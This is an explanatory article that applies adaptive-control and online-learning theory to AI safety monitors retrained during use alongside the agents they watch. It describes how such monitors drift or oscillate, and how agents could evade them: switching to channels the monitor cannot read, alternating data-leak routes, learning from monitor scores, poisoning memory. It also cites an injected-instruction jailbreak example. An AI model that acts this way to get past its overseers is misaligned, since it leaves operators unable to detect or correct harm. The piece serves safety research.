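# Stability of Safety Monitors That Update Online Alongside the AI Agents They Watch

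## Monitors that learn in use, and adaptive control

A safety monitor scores an AI agent's inputs, outputs, actions or internal states and can raise an alarm or block an action. The agent it monitors is called the watched system. In the simplest arrangement, developers set up the monitor before release and don't change it afterward. Some operators instead let it keep learning from alarms, human reviews and incident reports. An online update is a change made to the monitor during use, based on data gathered during use. Meanwhile, the agent keeps acting, partly under the monitor's influence, and its developers may be changing it too. Control engineers have studied similar systems since the 1950s under the name adaptive control, and they learned fairly early that a controller that retunes itself can become unstable.

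### What a monitor does, and why operators update it

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) study one of the simplest possible monitors. A second model, the verifier, scores the output as it appears, for example by estimating the probability that the text so far is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. The alarm may stop the output, trigger a stronger verifier or send the case to a person. The threshold stays fixed, and "online" in the title means that scoring happens in real time. Raising the threshold causes more false alarms, where the monitor flags harmless work, and fewer missed detections, where it fails to flag harmful work.

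Schirmer and colleagues use a set of labelled examples to pick a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate under a limit the operator chooses. The guarantee holds only if those examples come from the same distribution as the traffic being monitored. The verifier's fit to the data also matters. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs on one dataset, using a verifier fine-tuned on that dataset's training portion. On a second dataset, using the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard, they caught fewer than 80 percent. The datasets differ, so the gap is not all due to the tuning, but it gives an idea of how many harmful outputs a poorly fitted monitor may miss.

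Traffic drifts away from the labelled examples for several reasons. First, agents take on new tasks, and what counts as unsafe differs between workplaces, so *LiSA* (2026) has a guardrail learn from the mistakes that users report in its own setting. Second, attackers devise new prompts. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which grew out of work with the company Transurban, gives the example of a user who orders an assistant to ignore its instructions and explain how to drive through a toll point without paying. Third, developers replace the model being monitored. A monitor that reads a model's internal states is tied to that model. This is presumably why *D²-Monitor* (2026) recommends such a monitor where the model is fixed and suggests a text-only monitor for a provider serving many models. The evidence for this third reason is thinner than for the other two. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) goes furthest and continually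 adapts an agent's whole external safety system from experience in use.

### An autopilot that retunes itself

Adaptive control began with aircraft. Åström (2020) recounts in *Adaptive Control* that by the late 1950s the US Air Force had supersonic planes whose autopilots could not handle every flight condition. An autopilot turns a pilot's command into a movement of the control surfaces, and its gains are multipliers that set the size of that movement. The elevator, which tilts the nose up or down, has more effect in dense air than in thin air, so gains that suit one altitude are wrong at another. An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters, in this case the gains, while it controls the system. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky count the X-15 research aircraft among the first to fly with one.

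Control engineers call the system under control the plant, which here is the aircraft. The plant and its controller form a closed loop when the controller's action depends on the plant's measured output and that output depends on the action. The autopilot that Whitaker and colleagues designed at MIT also had a reference model, a small onboard calculation of how the designers wanted the aircraft to respond. The pilot's command goes to both the aircraft and the reference model. The error is the difference between their responses, and a second, outer loop uses it to adjust the gains.

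Åström works through the smallest useful case. Let y be the aircraft's output, say its pitch rate, u the elevator movement and r the pilot's command:

Plant: dy/dt = −ay + bu

Reference model: dyₘ/dt = −aₘyₘ + bₘr

Controller: u = θ₁r − θ₂y

Error: e = y − yₘ

The designers choose aₘ and bₘ but do not know a, which describes how quickly the aircraft settles, or b, which describes how strongly the elevator acts. If they knew both, they could fix the gains at θ₁ = bₘ/b and θ₂ = (aₘ − a)/b, and the aircraft would behave exactly like the reference model. With Åström's numbers (a = 1, b = 0.5, aₘ = bₘ = 2), these ideal gains are 4 and 2. If the aircraft climbs until the elevator has half its former effect, they become 8 and 4.

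### The MIT rule

Whitaker's group published its recipe for finding the gains in 1958, and it became known as the MIT rule:

dθ/dt = −γ · e · ∂e/∂θ

Here θ is any one of the gains, and dθ/dt is the rate at which it changes. The designer picks the adaptation gain γ, a positive number that makes learning faster when it is larger. The last factor, ∂e/∂θ, is the sensitivity, or how much the error would change if θ changed slightly. The product e · ∂e/∂θ is the slope of ½e² with respect to θ, so the rule moves each gain in the direction that reduces the squared error. This is gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks.

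The sensitivity depends on a and b, which are unknown, so designers substitute the reference model's dynamics for the aircraft's. In the example, the rule then multiplies the error by filtered versions of r and y, where the filter has the same lag as the reference model.

The rule was popular but unproven. Parks (1966), in *Liapunov redesign of model reference adaptive control systems*, called it heuristic and pointed out that certain inputs can make even quite simple systems unstable under it. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, attribute the instability mainly to the lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters. A correction that arrives late enough can push a gain the wrong way because the error has since changed sign.

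### A quantity that must not grow

Parks's remedy is based on an idea from the Russian mathematician Lyapunov. A Lyapunov function is a single number computed from everything that can be wrong with a system. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system runs. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, compare it to a distance or an energy. If such a function exists, the system never gets further from its target, by that measure, than it was at the start.

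For the autopilot, write k₁ and k₂ for the ideal gains and take

V = ½e² + (b/2γ) · [(θ₁ − k₁)² + (θ₂ − k₂)²]

The first term measures how badly the aircraft follows the reference model, the second how wrong the gains are. Differentiating V with the plant and model equations gives

dV/dt = −aₘe² + b(θ₁ − k₁) · [re + (1/γ)dθ₁/dt] + b(θ₂ − k₂) · [(1/γ)dθ₂/dt − ye]

Nobody can compute the factors that contain k₁ and k₂. But the square brackets hold only measured signals and the speeds of the gains, which the designer is free to choose. Choosing them so that both brackets are zero yields the stability-based update law:

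dθ₁/dt = −γ · e · r

dθ₂/dt = γ · e · y

The general form of this law is dθ/dt = −γ · e · φ, where the regressor φ is the set of signals that the gains multiply (here r and −y). The law differs from the MIT rule only in omitting the filter, so it uses r and y without the lag.

This leaves dV/dt = −aₘe², which is never positive, so V cannot grow and the error and gains stay bounded. V falls whenever the error is nonzero, but it starts at a finite value and cannot drop below zero. The integral of the squared error over all time is therefore at most V's starting value divided by aₘ. For example, if e and both gains start at zero and γ = 1, V starts at 5 and the integral is at most 2.5. An error that kept returning to some fixed size would eventually exceed any such limit unless its spikes became ever narrower. With a bounded command, the signals cannot change fast enough for that, so e goes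 to zero.

In continuous time, the argument works for any positive γ, and a larger γ tightens the bound. With γ = 5, the total is at most 0.5. These results depend on time being continuous, but computers update in discrete steps. Vernade and colleagues note that discrete updates add terms that grow with the step size, and that rigorous proofs typically need small adaptation gains or some other restraint on the update.

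### From the first flights to the proofs of 1980

The example is easy because it has one measured quantity and almost no lag. Real aircraft have more measured quantities and more lag, and the general proof took over a decade. Lindorff and Carroll's *Survey of Adaptive Control Using Liapunov Design* credits Rang, Shackcloth and Butchart, and Parks with the first adaptive laws that guaranteed stability. Except for plants that respond with little lag, Parks's method needed derivatives of the error, which are hard to measure cleanly. In 1974, Monopoli tried to avoid these derivatives by adding a correction signal to the error, forming an "augmented error".

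Engineers flew adaptive control systems before the theory was in place. Åström calls the period up to 1970 "the brave era", in which engineers would develop an idea, build a system, simulate it and fly. Flight tests of the MIT system on an F-101A fighter began in the summer of 1961. The X-15 used a different scheme, developed by Honeywell. One X-15 crashed in November 1967, and Åström attributes the crash to gain-changing logic that did not raise the gain fast enough.

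Several groups published stability proofs for broad classes of plant in 1979 and 1980. In *Discrete-time multivariable adaptive control*, Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines (1980) showed that, for controllers working in discrete time steps, all inputs and outputs stay bounded and the tracking error converges to zero.

### What the proofs assume

The guarantees hold for an idealised plant. *Adaptive Control - A Perspective*, an earlier lecture by Åström (2018), lists the first four conditions below for the 1980 theorem. The other two are built into the equations.

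- The designers know the plant's delay, the time from a control movement to its first effect on the output.
- They know the plant's order, or at least an upper limit on it. The order is the number of internal quantities needed to predict what the plant will do next; the aircraft above has one. Unmodeled dynamics, meaning delays and fast responses that the designer's model leaves out, break this condition.
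- They know the sign of the gain b, that is, whether a given elevator movement raises the nose or lowers it. With the sign wrong, the update law drives the gains away from their ideal values.
- Holding the output on target never takes an ever larger control signal. (Engineers say that the plant has stable zeros.)
- Nothing disturbs the plant. A disturbance v, such as a gust, adds a term e · v to dV/dt. When the error is small, that term can outweigh −aₘe², and V can then grow.
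- Ideal gains exist and stay put. A single jump does no lasting harm, since the argument simply starts again from a new V. Vernade and colleagues simulate one, cutting a plant's damping a hundredfold in mid-run, and the controller retunes itself. Continual change is another matter.

The condition about disturbances matters because the protection fails when the error is small, which is when the operator has the least reason to check. In the 1980s, researchers found that disturbances and unmodeled dynamics could destabilise adaptive controllers that had stability proofs.

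### Bounded, accurate, correct

Proofs that an adaptive system is stable establish less than the word "stable" may suggest. The 1980 theorem guarantees that the system is bounded, meaning that none of its signals or parameters grows without limit. A bounded system may still perform badly forever, but the theorem also guarantees that the error converges, meaning that the output approaches the reference model's output. These two guarantees do not imply that the system learns the correct parameters, which would require the gains to approach their ideal values.

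The autopilot shows why. Suppose the pilot holds the command at r = 1. The reference model settles at 1, and the aircraft does too whenever θ₁ = θ₂ + 2. The ideal gains of 4 and 2 satisfy this condition, but so do 3 and 1, and 2 and 0. At any of these pairs the error is zero and learning stops. With gains of 2 and 0, the aircraft responds only half as fast as the reference model, but nobody will notice until the pilot changes the command. Learning the correct parameters requires persistent excitation, meaning data that keep varying enough to determine every parameter.

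Adaptive control researchers have mostly accepted that a controller can behave well before it has learned the plant, or without ever learning it. Annaswamy and Fradkov regard this as a strength. That seems right for an autopilot, since the error is what matters and the autopilot measures it constantly. A safety monitor is in a worse position because it matters most in rare cases, and it can score well on ordinary traffic while its settings are wrong for an attack that has not yet happened.

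### From the autopilot to the monitor

Adaptive control and machine learning update parameters in much the same way. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) compares the update laws of the two fields, and in both, the parameters move by a step size times the slope of an error measure. But the paper also distinguishes problems in which the error depends only on the current parameters and data from problems in which the effect of wrong parameters passes through a plant (the system being controlled) before anyone can measure it. A monitor trained on a fixed archive of transcripts belongs to the first group. It starts to resemble the second once its blocks alter what the agent does next, or its alarms determine which cases reviewers can label.

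The resemblance is limited because an autopilot continuously compares its performance with a reference model written by engineers, whereas nobody has equations for safe behaviour. Schirmer and colleagues identify the lack of safety labels during use as one of the basic difficulties of monitoring. The sign of the gain is also uncertain, since stricter blocking could make an agent's next actions safer or only harder to see.

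Control engineers modified their update laws in response to the failures of the 1980s. Leakage continually pulls the parameters toward a reference value, projection keeps them inside a set fixed in advance, and a dead zone stops updates while the error is small. Gaudio and colleagues match these to regularisation, projected gradient descent and early stopping in machine learning, respectively. Whether they would steady a monitor depends on whether a monitor that learns in use, beside an agent that reacts to it, forms the kind of loop they were designed for.

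## Finding the feedback loops

Adaptive control is relevant to a monitor only if the monitor's decisions affect the data that the monitor or the agent later learns from. One way to check is to compare the training data that would follow if a single decision had gone the other way. Suppose a coding agent tries to delete a folder and the monitor blocks the command. This decision creates a learning loop if and only if allowing the command would have changed whether the next training example exists, what it contains or how it is labeled.

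The test builds on *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), which uses the language of control theory to classify loops in automated lending, hiring and policing. In this classification, a model can keep retraining on new data without forming such a loop, as long as every case enters the training set whatever the model decided. A loop forms when the decision determines which cases enter. A lender, for example, learns who repays only among people who received a loan. A decision can also feed back by changing who applies next, what the applicants are like, what the model can observe about them, or how the case turns out. For a monitor, the equivalents are the tasks users bring, the agent itself, the transcript the monitor reads and the result of the action.

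### Neither side changes

Even when the monitor and the agent are both frozen, there is feedback within a task. The monitor blocks the deletion, the agent reads the refusal and tries to move the folder instead, and the monitor scores the new command. This loop can go wrong, for example if the agent keeps retrying for hours, but it ends with the task. Nobody trains on the log, so the next task starts with the same monitor and agent. Because no parameters can drift, adaptive control doesn't help analyze this loop.

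Operators should check that both the monitor and the agent are frozen. An agent that keeps notes between tasks is not frozen, even if its model's weights never change. A customer who rents a model may not know whether it is being updated. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that there is little transparency about how often developers update deployed models.

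### Only the monitor changes

If the operator retrains the monitor on records from use, the result depends on how those records reach the training set. When the monitor blocks an agent from deleting a folder, nobody learns whether the deletion would have done harm. If reviewers see only flagged cases, they never label the harmful actions that the monitor passed. Pagan and colleagues describe a similar problem in predictive policing, which records crime only in the neighbourhoods that police patrol.

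Records can also look complete and still mislead. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) reviews 84 works on predictions that change what they predict. One example is a hospital model that predicts which patients will soon return. When a high-risk prediction triggers extra care that keeps a patient well, a model retrained on that record wrongly learns that such patients are low-risk. Similarly, if a monitor passes risky commands to an engineer who repairs them before they run, it could learn from the harmless outcomes in its log that the original commands were safe.

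A monitor that only logs its verdicts creates no feedback loop if reviewers draw their cases at random, because reversing a verdict changes neither what the agent does nor what reviewers see. If the monitor also blocks actions, random review does not remove the loop, because each block alters the rest of the transcript.

A monitor can also form a feedback loop with an attacker. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes DARWIN, a system that evolves jailbreak prompts by mutation and selection and trains successive guards on them. Because the attacks evolve through feedback, a guard's verdicts can shape the examples its successor sees. The paper also describes BraveGuard, which turns threats found in the outside world into training tasks, so its data seem to depend less on the guard's decisions. Both systems improved detection on their benchmarks, but Chen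 and colleagues caution that better detection today does not settle whether the training examples were safe to learn from.

### Only the watched system changes

An agent may change for reasons unrelated to the monitor's decisions, such as a release trained on newer code, and the monitor may then become outdated. Fybish and Susnjak call this external drift, as opposed to internal drift, which a model's own deployment causes. Even a frozen monitor can cause internal drift, because its decisions can enter the agent's training data.

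The most direct route is the agent's memory. After the blocked deletion, the agent writes itself a note. Recording that the folder is off limits makes the agent safer, but recording that the delete command gets refused may lead it to use a script next time. Chen and colleagues point to a different failure, in which an agent stores only its successes and loses the refusals and corrections that showed where a method was unsafe. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that shifting memories undermine any fixed rejection threshold, because poisoned entries come to look normal as the agent's behaviour adjusts around them.

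Filtering logs can also create a feedback loop. Suppose a developer has 1,000 transcripts, 50 of them harmful, and removes the 45 that the monitor catches before training the next model on the rest. The harmful share falls from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent, but the five remaining harmful transcripts are all of a kind the monitor misses. Anything harmful the next model learns from these logs will therefore be something this monitor fails to detect.

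The agent may even learn directly from the monitor's scores. The post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that such an agent would in effect be training to get past a trusted monitor. In all of these cases, the monitor is part of what the agent adapts to, so freezing the monitor does not remove the loop.

### Both change

*SafeCoEvo* describes a system in which an agent and its monitor learn from the same stream of tasks. The model that performs the tasks stays fixed, but the "harness" of prompts, memories, skills and permission rules around it changes after every task. The guard model's weights change at longer intervals. For each call to the guard, the system stores the context, the proposed action, the guard's verdict and the feedback that followed.

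One verdict can therefore affect the guard's later training in two ways. It enters the next training batch directly. It also shapes the trajectory from which the harness extracts new rules. Those rules change how the agent handles the next task, and the guard later trains on the resulting actions. This means the guard can train on data that its own errors helped produce.

Unsafe outcomes occurred in 28.4 percent of 1,024 benchmark tasks when neither the harness nor the guard learned, 18.0 percent when only the harness learned and 14.0 percent when both did. However, the guard trained only on experience from the first 512 tasks, so the feedback loop through its weights ran only once. The benchmarks also supplied feedback after every task, which few workplaces could do. The experiment is evidence that joint learning can help, but it cannot show whether the system would settle, oscillate or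 drift over dozens of rounds.

### Safety checks that assume a frozen model

Most safety evaluation assumes that a model doesn't change after testing, so the evaluators' report remains valid for the model people use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an invented coding assistant to explain how this assumption fails when a model's weights change during use. People who push back on a refusal are often legitimate developers, so an assistant that learns from user satisfaction gradually refuses less, even if no one attacks it. It may also pick up knowledge of exploits from security researchers, or learn to be more careful when a prompt looks like a test. Testing more often only partly helps, because the model also learns from the tests.

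These scenarios are hypothetical. In the same January 2026 piece, the Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models, and in October Chen and colleagues still described the parameters of deployed models as largely static. But agents with lasting memory already exist, and the two sources differ on how much that matters. The Initiative treats memory as the easier case because an operator can delete a harmful document but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that deletion may come too late because the agent may already have carried the content over into summaries, skills and workflow rules. Their point seems right for any agent that rewrites its own notes.

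The post on continual learning describes the problem as losing the "last-mover advantage". Developers now apply safety measures after almost everything else that shapes a model, but an agent that learns in use keeps changing afterward. Testing also gets harder because the agent may have months of memories that testers cannot easily imitate. According to the post, the risks are much smaller if updates are bounded, so that the agent cannot drift arbitrarily far from the version developers tested, and legible, so that people can read what it has learned.

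When the monitor changes as well, even its track record becomes hard to interpret. Suppose its catch rate rises from 80 percent in January to 90 percent in March. The monitor may have improved, or the agent may have stopped doing things the monitor often missed. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping versions of the evaluator and the agent, along with a fixed set of test cases. The operator can then run January's monitor on March's transcripts. If it also catches 90 percent, the rate rose because problems in the March transcripts were easier to catch.

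### Boundedness, assumed or proved

Online learning is the machine-learning theory of models that update after every example, but its guarantees may not be enough for a monitor. *Regret Analysis* (Gibson and Acharya, 2025) explains why. In a typical online-learning problem, the next input does not depend on the parameters the learner has just chosen. Tomorrow's air pressure, for instance, does not depend on today's forecast. It is then reasonable to assume that the inputs and the slopes of the loss stay below some fixed limit.

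In adaptive control, the inputs are the states of the plant, which depend partly on the controller's parameters. Bad parameters can make the states grow, and larger states can cause larger and worse updates. Control engineers therefore have to prove that the states have a limit, because assuming one would rule out by assumption the very failure they are studying.

The standard guarantee in online learning concerns regret:

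Reg(T) = Σ ℓₜ(θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓₜ(θ)

Both sums run over rounds 1 to T, θₜ is the set of parameters in use in round t, and ℓₜ(θ) is the loss that parameters θ incur in that round. Regret is therefore the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single setting in hindsight. For convex losses (roughly, bowl-shaped ones), gradient descent with steps that shrink like 1/√t keeps regret below a constant multiple of √T, so the average regret per round goes to zero. But the proof relies on the fixed limit on slopes, so the theorem doesn't apply if the loop can push the slopes past any limit.

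The shrinking steps are themselves a problem. After 10,000 rounds, a monitor on this schedule takes steps a hundredth of their original size, even if its agent has just changed. Gibson and Acharya compare this schedule with an adaptive-control rule that uses a step of α/(m + |x|²), where x is the current input and α and m are constants. This step shrinks when the input is large and recovers afterward. They also ask whether controllers designed for low regret are fit to deploy, since many add random exploratory signals while controlling a system. A monitor explores in this sense when it lets a suspicious action run to see what happens.

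### Low regret in a bad loop

Even where a low-regret guarantee holds, it may mean little if the other side reacts. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives an example in which a player chooses an action each round and an opponent sets the loss. The loss is 0 in the first round. In every later round, it is 1 if the player's first action was a particular one, and 0 otherwise. A player who started with that action loses 1 in every later round yet has zero regret, because choosing a different action in any of those rounds would not have changed that round's loss.

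The same thing could happen to a monitor. An operator launches it with very strict settings. The agent notes that a certain tool gets blocked and does the work through a channel the monitor cannot read. From then on the monitor detects nothing, but its regret is zero because no other setting would do better.

Arora and colleagues instead propose policy regret, which compares the learner's cost with what a fixed choice would have cost if the opponent had reacted to that choice from the start. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) finds that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive opponent. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also treats policy regret as the right benchmark.

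For any learner, some adaptive opponent forces policy regret, the stricter measure, to grow in proportion to time. If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, a learner can do better by holding each choice for longer than m rounds, which can turn a regret bound of order √T into a policy-regret bound of order T^(2/3). An agent with a permanent memory file has no such m, unless the operator periodically clears the file.

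A system's deviations can also grow while regret stays low. *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Karapetyan, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for linear systems with linear controllers and under some technical conditions, regret that grows no faster than in proportion to time implies stability, provided every deviation adds to the cost. Its counterexample drops that condition by counting later costs less than earlier ones. As an illustration, suppose a deviation starts at 1 and grows by 5 percent per step, and the cost at step t is 0.8^t times the squared deviation. After 100 steps the deviation is about 130, but the total cost never exceeds 8.5, and regret cannot exceed the total cost. Harm that nobody labels has the same effect for a monitor, because it adds nothing to the measured loss, however much of it there is.

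### Translating the terms

If a monitor does sit in a learning loop, the vocabulary of adaptive control translates roughly as follows.

| Control term | Monitor counterpart | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The agent with its tools, memory and users | Nobody has its equations, and it may pursue goals |
| Controller parameters | The monitor's thresholds, rules or weights | Weights can number in the billions |
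| Control signal | Allow, block or escalate | A few discrete options, not a smooth range |
| Reference model | Safety policy and reviewers' judgements | Covers only the cases people examine |
| Error | Gap between the verdict and the reviewer's label | Arrives late or never |
| Adaptation gain | Size and frequency of updates | Few |
| Disturbance | Wrong labels, new tasks, attacks | Attackers may choose attacks to suit the monitor |
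| Unmodeled dynamics | Review delays, the agent's hidden memory | Hard to bound in advance |

The adaptation gain carries over best to monitors because an operator can set it directly. Labels may take weeks to arrive, and unflagged cases may never get one, so the error is the hardest term to carry over.

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) contains a similar dictionary for AI agents, but with the agent as the controller of a physical system. Memory is an extra internal state that may drift if nothing bounds it, and a tool call introduces switching and delay. In monitoring, the agent is the plant instead. Eslami and Yu's warning that slow adaptation and infrequent switching between controllers can each be stable alone but may be unstable together still applies. An operator combines the two by retraining a monitor while switching between a verifier that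 uses little compute and one that uses a lot. The paper's stability conditions would be hard to check here because they depend on a mathematical model of the plant.

### Objections to the translation

A monitor's detection can oscillate or vanish even though its score lies between 0 and 1 and projection would keep its parameters bounded. Boundedness is therefore the wrong test of stability.

Suppose an agent can leak data by email or by file upload, and a small monitor can cover only one of these routes well at a time. Guided by its memory of past refusals, the agent uses the poorly covered route each week. Each weekend the operator retrains the monitor on that week's leaks. The monitor switches between email and uploads, always a week late, and catches almost nothing, even though it scores perfectly on the latest incidents after each retraining. A monitor that always covered email would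 have caught nothing, because the agent would have used uploads throughout. Ordinary regret is misleading here because it scores that monitor against the logged leaks, half of which went by email.

Fybish and Susnjak list such oscillation among the known risks of retraining a model on data it has influenced. They also report that repeated retraining may fail to converge or may converge to a model far from the best one. In an extreme case, the monitor flags nothing. If reviewers see only flagged cases, it then receives no new labels and stays useless, but it is stable because retraining leaves it unchanged.

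The lack of a trusted reference model is a more serious objection. Chen and colleagues partly answer it by proposing to run a fixed set of safety probes at the start and again later, then measure the distance between the two sets of decisions. This gives the operator a fixed point of comparison, but as they note, the distance doesn't show the direction of the change, so people still have to judge whether the new decisions are safer. Probes also don't specify the right response at every moment, as an autopilot's reference model does.

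The classical proofs need the unknown parameters to enter linearly, as the gains do in the autopilot example, but a neural network's parameters generally do not. Boffi and Slotine (2019), in *Implicit Regularization and Momentum Algorithms in Nonlinear Adaptive Control and Prediction*, describe the general nonlinear problem as unsolved, though they prove convergence in special cases where the model is convex in its parameters or satisfies a monotonicity condition. Functions that pass a weighted sum of known features through a steadily rising curve can meet the monotonicity condition. A monitor that keeps its network frozen and trains only a final scoring layer has this form, so restricting what may change brings it closer to the theory. This restriction alone does not make the theorem apply, because the proofs also require a known relation between the parameters and the plant's error. Boffi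 and Slotine add that designers cannot simply insert a regularisation term into an adaptive controller without affecting its stability and performance. Although leakage and regularisation have similar formulas, a setting that works in ordinary training may therefore not be safe in a feedback loop.

Finally, an agent, unlike an aircraft under autopilot, may respond to its monitor on purpose and try to defeat it. Some adaptive-control proofs partly cover this case, because they hold for every disturbance below a fixed size, including one that an opponent picks. Gibson and Acharya concede that such results are the closest the field comes to adversarial proofs. But an agent that finds a blind spot need not keep its effects below that size, and the result of Arora and colleagues rules out a general guarantee against opponents with unlimited memory.

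The best available response is to limit what the agent can learn about the monitor. The post on continual learning recommends keeping a trusted monitor's scores from the agent. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping enforcement credentials and audit records where the agent cannot alter them, drawing partly on the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They add that the monitor need not be completely invisible. In practice it can't be, because an agent has to know that an action was blocked before it can do something else.

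## Choosing which part of the monitor may change

Suppose a monitor blocks a coding agent from deleting temporary build files, and an engineer reports the block as a mistake. The operator can correct the monitor in several ways. One is to store the case, so that the monitor sees it again when a similar deletion comes up. Another is to write a rule that lets agents delete build files. The operator can also train the monitor on the corrected example, either by changing its original weights or by adding a small set of new weights beside them. (Lowering the monitor's sensitivity would help too, but it would make the monitor more lenient about everything.)

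| | Takes effect | How people can inspect it | How to undo it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored case | Next decision | Read it | Delete the case | Misses variants |
| Written rule | Next decision | Read it, then test how the model applies it | Delete the rule and whatever came from it | Too broad |
| Added weights | After training | Only by testing | Detach the whole set | Learns to block too much |
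| Original weights | After training | Only by testing | Restore a saved copy | Loses older abilities |

### Speed and reversal

A language-model monitor reads stored cases and rules in its prompt, so they can influence its next decision. Training is slower, though mostly because of the work around it. The small guard in *AdaptiveGuard* needs 0.6 seconds for one training step, but *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard in production at the company Sangfor that takes 16 to 24 hours to learn a new threat. People spend about two of those hours confirming the threat, and the rest goes to generating examples, checking them and training.

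*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared learning through text with learning through weights in agents that do tasks, not in monitors. A model with 9 billion parameters worked through 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database. It completed 28.8 percent of them without learning. Replaying its earlier attempts in the prompt gave most of the gain, raising this to 49.4 percent, and training its weights as well raised it to 51.6 percent. However, agents that learned only through text often failed to inspect the current task or verify their work, and training the weights partly restored these habits. A monitor might develop the same fault, matching an action to a familiar rule without looking closely at the action.

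Chen and colleagues note that deleting a bad rule may not be enough, because the same evidence may also have changed test cases or even rollback records. When lessons are stored in weights, an operator who finds that one of fifty was wrong cannot remove it alone, only the whole set of added weights. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) contrasts added weights, which can be detached to leave the original model exactly as it was, with changes to the core weights, which are hard to reverse. This difference mostly depends on nobody having kept the original weights, because an operator who saves a copy before each update can restore the earlier model exactly in either case.

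### How rules go wrong

A rule covers only the cases its author anticipated. Ming and colleagues argue that accumulated rules miss attacks that take a new form, and that stored cases generalise weakly to variants of the same attack.

Rules can also get worse as a model rewrites them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. The model turned the correct solutions into written lessons and revised those lessons after every puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only 10 of the 19. Summarising all the solutions in a single pass did no harm, so the repeated rewriting caused the damage, not bad evidence. In a longer test, four frontier models managed their own memories for 400 steps. All four improved at first, then fell 10 to 22 points from their peaks.

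Zhang and colleagues found that the lessons lost the conditions under which they applied, and that the models merged cases that did not belong together. The build-file rule could decay in the same way, from "agents may delete build files they created in this task" to "agents may delete build files" and then to "agents may delete temporary files", without any single revision looking alarming. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a more abrupt failure, in which a model that rewrites all its notes at once compresses them into a short summary and loses most of the detail. Keeping the raw cases protects against both failures, because people can check a rule against the incidents behind it or rewrite it from them.

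These experiments used agents that solve tasks. A guard's rules may be shorter and simpler, but the cost of a bad one is higher.

### How weights go wrong

Training a guard model on harmless data can destroy its ability to refuse harmful prompts. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) trained three guard models on 2,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 85 percent of harmful test prompts before the training and none afterward. WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35 percent to 5 percent. Hossain and colleagues propose that a guard stores its knowledge of harm in a few internal directions, which training on something else easily overwrites.

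The test used only 20 harmful prompts and sorted the answers by keyword. After training, none of Granite Guardian's answers was a refusal or harmful help, so the model may have lost the ability to answer as a guard. An operator would notice that quickly. The training data were also unrelated to judging safety, whereas an operator would normally train on labelled verdicts. Even so, the experiment shows that clean data are not enough to make an update safe.

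Sangfor limits this risk by training each round's guard from the base model, on all the data kept so far, rather than updating the deployed guard. A bad round, once discarded, therefore has no effect on the weights of later guards. Over six rounds, from April to June 2026, the guard learned six new threats, and its scores on six general safety benchmarks ended between 0.2 points lower and 3 points higher than they began.

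Earlier guards still influence later ones through the data. In each round, the current guard grades the new examples. The system keeps every example the guard gets wrong or scores with low confidence, and only some of the rest. Restarting from the base model therefore removes drift in the weights but not in the collected data.

### AdaptiveGuard: training on unfamiliar prompts

*AdaptiveGuard* trains a small set of added weights whenever a prompt looks unlike anything in its training data. The guard is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, trained on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts in ordinary language. It also learned from 17,176 jailbreak prompts to separate familiar prompts from unfamiliar ones.

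In use, the guard first turns each prompt x into a list of numbers, f(x), taken from one of its last layers. It then measures how far this list lies from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe prompt:

d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

Here c is either "safe" or "unsafe", μ_c is the average of that class, and Σ describes how ordinary prompts vary. Dividing by Σ makes a difference count for less in a direction where ordinary prompts already vary a lot. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, such as the distance that only 1 percent of training prompts exceed, the guard treats the prompt as unfamiliar and trains on it.

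The training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A weight matrix W stays frozen, and the guard uses W + BA in its place, where B and A are thin matrices that training may change. For a 768 by 768 matrix, this means training 49,152 numbers instead of 589,824.

The developers tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreak prompts of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts. It caught 95.5 percent of the jailbreaks, and 96.8 percent of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. The second figure depends on the test mix, in which more than half of the prompts were jailbreaks. By these figures, the detector wrongly flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts. If 100 of every 10,000 prompts in real traffic were jailbreaks, it would flag about 95 of them along with about 340 ordinary prompts. Someone would have to label the flagged prompts before the guard could safely train on them.

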